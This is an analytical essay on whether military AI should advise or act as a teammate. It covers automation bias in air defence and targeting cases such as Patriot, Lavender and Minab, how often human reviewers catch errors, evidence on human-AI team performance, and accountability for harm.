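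On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (petition summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

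Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control weapons, or whether a supplier should set such limits. Contracts are an unreliable way to set them. A supplier may know more than anyone about how its model fails, but it cannot watch how the armed forces use the model, and the government can switch to a competitor that sets fewer conditions. Limits in law or military policy would apply no matter which company won the contract.

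### "Minotaurs, not centaurs"

Sparrow and Henschke doubt an assumption behind the arguments so far, that keeping AI in a supporting role keeps people in charge. Scharre had popularised the "centaur", with a human head on a horse's body, as an image of people directing machines in war. Sparrow and Henschke expect more "minotaurs", with a bull's head on a human body, in which machines direct people.

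Their argument is that AI is already good at tasks such as ranking targets, while robots struggle to carry ammunition through mud or clear a building, so it is often easier to replace the person who decides than the person who does the physical work. As battles speed up, commanders will want AI to set priorities, partly to protect their own troops. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, soldiers will rarely overrule a system that is usually right, and they will eventually treat its advice as an order.

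Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and from which shelf. The software also determines where goods are stored, so workers could not find them without it. A military equivalent would be a gun crew that moves, loads and maintains a gun while software selects the targets. No commander would need to formally put such software in charge, since it could begin as an assistant in an infantry soldier's headset.

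Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the moral objections that a machine that sends soldiers to their deaths cannot respect them as people, and that it cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that makes power less arbitrary. But they concede that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They remain uneasy about giving machines such authority, but think the case for doing so is remarkably strong if it wins battles and saves friendly lives.

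Scharre argues that armed forces can choose how they use AI, just as China and the United States have chosen differently on facial recognition. Scharre thinks some tasks should stay with people even if machines could do them, and suggests that decisions about using force are the essence of the military profession. Sparrow agrees in at least one case, and would never let a machine's advice decide when to start a war. But Sparrow also doubts that choosing will be easy when the other side's AI is winning.

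Another answer is that people may still be in charge higher up. An AI squad leader could report to a human captain, and Sparrow and Henschke accept that the same force can look like a centaur or a minotaur depending on where one draws its boundary. Human command at higher levels would preserve political and military control over the war, though it would change little for the soldiers in the squad.

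Sparrow and Henschke's forecast also depends on robots staying clumsy. Better robots could do the physical work that soldiers would otherwise do under a machine's direction. However, Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software needed for such robots might also make AI better at command. The minotaur is still only a forecast, but it shows a weakness in the case for augmentation, because giving AI a formally advisory role does not by itself keep people in charge.

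### Which reasons depend on today's technology?

The reliability argument for keeping AI in a supporting role is mostly about present technology. It should stop applying to each task once systems demonstrably outperform people at it in realistic conditions, though it may apply again when an enemy changes tactics. Much of the worry about predictability should also fade as developers get better at testing agents and restricting what they can access. Some will remain, because any person or system free to choose how to do a job can surprise colleagues.

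The legal argument is partly about ability and partly about responsibility. AI may come to recognise a surrender or estimate civilian harm better than a tired officer, but the legal duty would still rest with people.

Deception will remain a threat because enemies will also try to deceive the systems that replace today's. But it threatens people and advisory software too, so it is a stronger reason for independent checks than for keeping AI out of teammate roles. Legitimacy depends on what citizens and allies will accept, which better technology may influence but cannot determine.

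The worry about skills could grow as AI improves, because officers who rarely need to correct a planner get less practice and may not know what to do when it fails. Better AI also strengthens the case for teammate roles, because a reliable agent can be trusted with more work. In the Anthropic dispute, a dependable model would remove the company's stated objection to autonomous weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance easier.

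## Does human approval of AI advice amount to control?

Armed forces keep AI in a supporting role so that people stay in control, but a person who has to approve a machine's advice can still have little influence over what happens. An officer controls a decision only if they would reject the advice when there was good reason to. To do that, they must be willing to doubt the system, have enough time to check its advice, and have some idea of what it has left out.

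*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, describes how control can shrink while formal authority stays the same. An AI system does more of the ranking and filtering before anyone gets involved, the pace of operations leaves less time to think, and the decision-maker gradually becomes a supervisor. The essay offers no measurements, but accidents, wars and experiments provide some evidence.

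### Patriot and Aegis

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the bias affected two similar American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can leave the decision to fire to the crew or, in their most automatic modes, fire unless a person stops them.

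US Army guidance made automatic mode the default for the Patriot missile defence system, partly because crews have so little time to stop a ballistic missile. Crew training relied on rote drills. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person had to confirm the target before it could fire. The person confirmed a target that the software had misidentified.

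The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and the shootdowns accounted for two of 11 Patriot launches, Breaking Defense reports. After the first, the Army introduced new safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, but the second still happened. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

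The Navy expected more of its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But people can also make mistakes when the system is correct. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an early Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

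The comparison suggests that training and default settings can give people very different amounts of influence over similar software. It cannot show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents were few and happened in different wars. The Vincennes crew used their own judgement more than the Patriot crews did but made a worse mistake, which shows that control and accuracy are separate matters.

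Automation bias may also grow as systems improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

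### Lavender and the time for each decision

AI can leave less time for each decision because it lets fewer people handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the labour saved was probably searching and copying, but some of the support staff may also have noticed mistakes.

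The best-known allegation of rushed approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to score Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account based on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the account, as quoted by Longreads (2024), people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and one source spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, reported that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve that many names in about five working weeks.

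The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this description. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Some evidence counts against the first part of that denial. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It could not establish when or where the military used such tools, or what other intelligence its officers relied on.

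The claim about 20 seconds is also disputed. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think that it was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. Human Rights Watch likewise notes reports that officers set the score above which a person could become a target.

The two accounts differ on where humans exercised control. If officers approved names in 20 seconds, their approval added almost no control. If commanders set the threshold knowing the error rate, they made a real decision, but made it once for thousands of people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without access to the military's systems.

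### What the reviewer never sees

Even a careful officer with plenty of time can judge only the targets the software presents, and may never learn of a more important one it left out.

A target list that favours whoever is easiest to find can change how a force fights, even if a person approves every strike. Peter Layton suggests in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that something like this happened in Gaza. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, and ordinary fighters, who were easier to find quickly than senior commanders, came to dominate the lists. Layton relies partly on the disputed reports about Lavender, and Israel might have chosen to attack those fighters anyway, but the mechanism is plausible.

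How much this matters depends on the system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people may choose differently when software presents the same facts differently, but they also argue that critics should name the system they mean. One of their examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which the company says can notify users when events meet conditions they have set. A person who sets those conditions knows roughly what the alerts will miss, but it is much harder to know what a ranking that a model has learned from data will miss.

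The most serious case from 2026 is the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that a UN mission reported 157 deaths and that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. According to a newsletter post, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the inquiry described to Bloomberg outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the findings, which list AI as one cause among several.

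David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even so, a person who checked the recommendation against the same outdated images may have found that they matched. Only newer evidence would have exposed the mistake. It remains unclear how much Maven contributed and what the person who approved the strike saw.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second AI system could help if it uses newer images or different sources, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it relies on the same database.

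### Experiments on following AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly obscured in the image. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation, right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst".

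People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but extensive knowledge seems to make them more cautious. However, these figures include people who rightly corrected a mistake, so they don't measure automation bias.

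In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias in the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

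These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. The public had taken part three years earlier, and West Point may attract people who are already more careful. Both groups often kept their own answer when the AI was right, although that could reflect self-confidence as much as distrust of the AI. The task, matching three features of an aircraft, was also much simpler than judging a file of intelligence about a building.

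Language models may be harder to resist because they can argue for their answers. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school, in which users spent less and less time checking the AI's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study from February found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither study tested officers, so the effects may differ in size in a headquarters.

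### How many errors get through?

The effect of human review depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, that 10% are wrong, and that reviewers catch 30% of the errors. Then:

errors that pass = 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 70

If the reviewers also approve all 900 correct recommendations, 70 of the 970 they approve are wrong, so review has cut the error rate from 10% to about 7.2%. That is useful, but probably a much smaller reduction than most people imagine when they hear that a person approved every target.

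More time should raise the catch rate, but it quickly becomes expensive. The catch rates in this table are guesses:

| Time per recommendation | Assumed catch rate | Errors that pass | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 90 | 6 hours |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 70 | 33 hours |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 40 | 167 hours |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 20 | 500 hours |

A team with 33 hours for review could give all 1,000 recommendations two minutes each, or 200 of them ten minutes each. If it chose the 200 at random, it would approve 8 errors instead of 70, and about 4% of the approved recommendations would be wrong. But 800 recommendations would go unused, which a commander may find hard to accept during a war. Extra time would also achieve little in a case like Minab unless reviewers had newer evidence.

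Better AI can improve the results while making the reviewers matter less. Suppose the next version is wrong only 2% of the time, and reviewers relax and catch just 10% of its errors. In 1,000 recommendations, the reviewers correct only two errors and 18 pass, down from 70. If the commander then uses ten times as many recommendations, 180 errors pass, more than with the older system.

Armed forces could measure their catch rate, but counting rejections is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects 5% of recommendations may be rejecting good ones. A useful log would record:

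- what the system recommended, how confident it was and which version was running
- the evidence on the reviewer's screen, and how old it was
- the options that the system ranked lower or left out
- the reviewer's own judgement before seeing the advice, if they made one
- how long the reviewer spent and which other sources they opened
- the final decision, and what a separate team later found to be true.

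The last item is the hardest, because a strike may destroy the evidence. Units could plant known errors in exercises, or fully investigate a random sample of real recommendations, including ones that reviewers approved. To estimate a catch rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would need about 80 errors. If 10% of real recommendations are wrong, finding that many would mean investigating about 800. The US Senate committee's draft rule would require weapons with autonomy to keep records of how they selected targets, but those records would not include any of this information about the human reviewers.

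### Ways to strengthen the check

Training is an obvious remedy. The West Point results and the contrast between Patriot and Aegis are consistent with training helping, but neither isolates its effect. The content of the training probably matters as much as the amount. Crews who practise only with a system that is always right will learn to agree with it, so exercises need to include cases where the system is wrong.

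Displays could also show how uncertain a system is. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This suggests that information about reliability helps people who know how to use it. But the cadets read a general description of the adviser, so the result may not apply to a confidence score on each recommendation. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues also suggests that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

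Another option is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results do not show how much answering first helps. Doing so also takes much of the time that AI is supposed to save. An analyst cannot watch all of 10,000 hours of video, but could watch a few randomly chosen hours and compare the results with the software's.

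Limits on pace would give reviewers more time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds put people under more time pressure but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may explain only part of the difference. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces run through their prepared targets and the demand for new ones grows. Commanders might find it easier to resist that demand if they had set a minimum review time before the war, at least for strikes near homes and schools. Such a limit would make no sense against an incoming missile, when a crew has only a few seconds to approve a shot and so has little control anyway.

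Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike might still anger an ally or a community whose help the force needs. If AI can gather the facts for the legal question faster, commanders could spend the time they save on the policy question instead of on more targets.

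### Loss of skill and judgement

All of these remedies need people who could do the job without the machine, and relying on it may erode that ability. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. The accident raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. But Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of automation bias, also describe a confusing flood of alerts, so lost skill was at most one of the causes. Automation has also made flying much safer overall.

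Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly *coup d'œil*. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability by practising independent judgement, so an officer who has deferred to AI since the start of their career may never acquire it. They also worry that commanders who use the same kinds of model will miss the same surprises. They want commanders to record their reasoning, colleagues to challenge it, and headquarters to stay able to work without AI.

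Units could test this worry with the same planted errors they use to measure the catch rate. If the errors stay equally difficult but reviewers catch fewer of them each year, the reviewers are probably losing either the skill to spot mistakes or the habit of looking for them.

### When approval is real

Imagining a system switched off helps to show who holds a task. A similar test of whether approval amounts to control is to imagine removing the person who gives it. If the results would be much the same even when the system is wrong, that person is not controlling the decision. The test has to focus on cases where the system is wrong, because a good reviewer of a reliable system will rarely need to object.

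AI augments an analyst who has an hour to check each target on a ranked list against a second source, regularly stops bad recommendations and sometimes searches for targets the list has missed. But when an officer approves names every few seconds, the software effectively chooses the targets. It starts the work and selects whom to put forward, and everyone else organises their work around its list. It is then acting as a teammate, whatever it is called. The same is true of the refuelling planner once staff accept its changes without reading them.

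A commander may have good reasons to give a system such a role, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who did the job before. But the commander has to decide in advance which targets the system may propose and how many errors are acceptable, because an officer with 20 seconds for each name cannot make those decisions.

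## Do people and AI perform better together?

A reviewer who catches only some of an AI system's mistakes is still worth having if the two together do better than either would alone. Supporters of augmentation and of teammate roles both tend to assume they do. Many experiments seem to confirm it, but they compare the pair only with an unaided person, so they don't show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

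### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warship has to classify 1,000 radar tracks as civilian or hostile. An officer working alone gets 700 right, and the software alone gets 900 right. The officer then sees the software's answer for each track and can accept or overrule it. The officer corrects 30 of the software's 100 mistakes, but also overrules it on 60 tracks that it had right:

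correct answers = 900 + 30 − 60 = 870

The pair is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the officer alone and 90% for the software alone. A trial that didn't test the software alone would show that the pair beat the officer by 17 percentage points, but not that it did three points worse than the software.

Reviewers who reject good advice do more damage as software improves, because there is more good advice to reject. When software is 90% accurate and an officer catches 30% of its mistakes, the two together are less accurate than the software alone if the officer also overrules more than about 3.3% of its correct answers. When the software is 98% accurate, that limit falls to about 0.6%.

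### Two reviews of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by how widely the scores vary.

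The outcome depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, because it used the same set-up for several tasks and the AI was 73% accurate in these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
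|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, pairs seemed to do better (g = 0.19), but there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Classifying a radar track is a decision task, while drafting a plan is closer to a creation task, although choosing between finished plans is a decision task.

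Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the review is now mainly a historical baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data from 420 of them. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall looks larger than the one in the 2024 review, but the intervals overlap, so it is not good evidence that pairs have got worse.

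Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether adding a person helped. The update also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. Newer models will beat unaided people at more tasks, and adding a person has tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI is better.

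The update did find that pairs performed better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The newer finding is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but it suggests that the usual arrangement, in which AI advises and a person decides, may be part of the problem.

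### AI battle plans in the DASH trials

The US Air Force's DASH experiments are the most prominent military tests of AI in planning. In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with software that developers had built during the event. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that teams with the software took a seventh of the time to decide. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about the same rate of error. But the teams used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

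DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing a weapon for each target. Henley describes a comparison of people working alone with people using AI, in which the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the release, the software was as accurate as people, but in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. At that rate, a list of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones.

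Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series, was more cautious than the release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while staff took 16 minutes to write three, but that some of the AI plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives an example of a typical mistake, choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A reviewer needs to know the weapon well to notice such an error.

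At DASH 3, in September 2025, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain planned operations such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. According to the Air Force Test Center, the best AI tool took less than a minute to generate plans, and 97% of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

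The Air Force scored the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Neither account names the scorers, gives their criteria or explains whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, so a headquarters should expect a typical one to do worse.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training, and participants had an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material. People forgot some of it, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. Writing these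 plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, and operators added events such as airfield closures by hand.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI is twice as good as experienced planners at familiar work. They are weaker reasons to doubt the result for unfamiliar work, which would be common in a real war.

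DASH 3 doesn't show whether people and AI perform better together, because the Air Force published no score for plans that people had chosen or edited with the software's help. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If people can turn such drafts into sound plans, they might do better with the software than it does alone. But if 97% of the drafts are already sound, editing could easily make them worse.

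The 2026 trials have not yet filled this gap. In May the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said their team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. This is one team's account of its speed, from a trial in which operators also helped developers improve the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial that again compared runs with and without AI tools, but gives no results.

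### A synthetic pilot with two human crewmates

DASH tested planning aids. The best-documented experiments on machines with a role of their own are older. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating by text. No member could do the job without the other two. The navigator told the pilot where to go, the pilot agreed a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

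The researchers ran 30 crews through five 40-minute missions. In ten crews, the pilot was a computer model of human cognition. In another ten, it was a student with no experience, and in the other ten, it was a trained experimenter who made sure information reached people on time. Students filled the other two positions in every crew. Scores in the table are out of 1,000, and higher is better.

| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at each target |
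|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model | 293 | 608 | 820 |
| Inexperienced student | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Trained experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as crews of novices, since the difference between 293 and 249 could be due to chance. The crews with the synthetic pilot took longer to get a good photograph of each target. The synthetic pilot's own score fell over the first four missions, while the students' scores rose.

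In 120 earlier test runs with simple software agents in the other two positions, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, higher than even the trained experimenter's score. With human crewmates, it did worse than a novice. Technical faults probably explain some of the drop, because the synthetic pilot stopped communicating in four missions and Cooke and colleagues had to estimate the missing scores. But its crews also sent fewer routine updates than the experimenter's crews, repeated their requests more often, and did not learn to anticipate what others would need.

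*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the published account of the experiment, concludes that a machine could one day be a full teammate but needs to get better at working with a team. Part of its weakness was that participants had to write to the machine pilot in set phrases, which a modern language model would easily fix. A new experiment would have to test whether such a model would tell a photographer about a change of course at the right moment, without being asked.

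Two more recent sources suggest that coordination is still difficult. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, describes mixed teams as rigid and slow to reorganise when something unexpected happens, though much of its evidence comes from remotely piloted aircraft. *When robots reshape teams* reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which teams found an average of 4.7 victims with a human navigator and 4.2 with a robot. That difference could be due to chance, but the mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator.

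### Newer tests for aircrew

Recent tests of AI for aircrew are either very small or leave out the comparison needed to show whether people and AI perform better together. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five questions about tactics for two aircraft against one. On the first question, two of the models averaged 4.67 out of 5. With only three raters, a one-point change by one pilot would move that average by a third of a point. The ratings also measure only whether the pilots approved of the answers, not whether they would fly better with them.

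*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a test in which four Brazilian analysts and an AI system answered ten questions on doctrine. Three analysts answered all ten correctly, while the fourth analyst and the AI each got eight. The AI finished in seven minutes, and the analysts took between 15 and 42. These scores compare the analysts with the AI and do not measure how they perform together.

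The tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft have a similar gap. Published accounts show that an uncrewed jet can carry out an F-22 pilot's orders, but not whether the two together win more simulated fights than two crewed jets would. The air force could also compare a pilot directing three uncrewed jets with the extra crewed fighter that about the same money would buy. The baseline should be the best other force available, because comparing the pair with "the machine alone" makes little sense for a mission that one aircraft could not fly by itself.

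### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

A pair can outperform its better member only if the two make different mistakes. On the warship, the officer is wrong about 30% of tracks and the software about 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 30 tracks in 1,000, so someone who always knew which of them to believe could get about 970 right. If the officer is also wrong about every track that the software gets wrong, that person could get only about 900 right. Mistakes overlap when both rely on the same evidence, as may have happened before the Minab strike.

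The second requirement is knowing when to trust the AI over one's own judgement. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the officer alone would have been right on about 70 of the software's 100 mistakes, yet in the example corrects only 30. Automation bias can cause this, but people can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone mentions a pilot in tests by the US defence research agency DARPA who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous and switched it off before it could help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it, which would explain the results for birds and hotel reviews.

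*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) used simulation to test how well a manager could choose between the decisions of a program that imitated humans and those of a much stronger machine. An ideal manager, who always picked the better decision, got much better results than either partner alone. A manager with expert knowledge achieved only a moderate part of that gain, and more expertise soon stopped helping much. Even a weaker human partner may therefore improve the results, but it is hard to tell when to choose the human's decision.

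Coordination also takes time. The software wrote ten plans in eight seconds, but if an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the review takes 50 minutes. Staff could have written three plans of their own in 16 minutes. The synthetic pilot's crewmates lost time to repeated requests and late information.

### Choosing a role

Dividing the work can avoid some of these problems. Suppose the warship's software has low confidence in its answers for 200 of the 1,000 tracks. It gets 760 of the other 800 right, but only 140 of the 200. If the officer takes over those 200, he or she has five times as long for each and might get 170 right. The total would then be 930, more than either the officer or the software gets right alone. This works only if the software's confidence scores show which tracks it is likely to get wrong, and neural networks' confidence scores are often unreliable.

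With this division, the software classifies 800 tracks without anyone approving them. Because it has its own share of the work, the arrangement that makes the best use of the officer is closer to a teammate role than to augmentation. This argument for teammate roles does not depend on speed or a shortage of staff. It is still a hypothesis for military work, because the evidence for dividing tasks is mostly civilian and the synthetic pilot shows that a machine with its own task can make work harder for the people working with it.

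The experiments support augmentation where people are better than the machine. An experienced analyst who knows a region well will probably benefit from software that suggests targets, and will often know when to ignore it.

Where the machine alone is better, asking a person to approve each answer will on average make the results less accurate. Armed forces may still want human approval for legal reasons, to keep the public's trust, or to preserve skills, but they should then accept that it leads to extra mistakes and try to measure them. On the warship, it leads to 30 more wrong answers per 1,000.

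A count of mistakes also doesn't show how serious they are. Suppose the 30 errors that the officer corrects are all airliners that the software called hostile, and the 60 that the officer introduces are all hostile aircraft now classed as civilian. If shooting down an airliner is more than twice as bad as missing a hostile aircraft, the ship is better off with the officer, despite the lower accuracy. A commander could also keep the officer in case an enemy changes to tactics that the software misjudges. That is a good reason only if officers do better in such cases, which exercises can test by scoring the officer, the software and the pair against the same unfamiliar tactics.

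## Who is accountable when an AI teammate causes harm?

Even the most accurate combination of people and AI will sometimes kill the wrong people. Asking "who is accountable?" afterwards runs together four questions, which can have different answers:

- Who is morally to blame? Blame is fair only if a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the important facts.
- Who is criminally liable? A court must find that a person committed a defined crime, which usually requires a guilty state of mind.
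- Is the state responsible? A state answers for breaches of international law by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of anything.
- Who must explain what happened and put it right? This has to be someone who can get at the facts and has the authority to change equipment, training or orders.

### Why a machine cannot take a person's place

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it makes sense to blame something only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering that people take seriously, which dismantling a drone does not. A machine that could suffer so would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite view. But even if punishing a robot achieved something, that would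 not settle whether anyone should have sent the robot.

Criminal law has a similar problem, because a machine can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "mens rea gap", after the legal term for a guilty mind.

State responsibility is simpler. Under Article 4 of the international rules on the subject, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. Armed forces are such an organ, so Malik and colleagues conclude that their actions count as the state's whether a person or a machine carried them out.

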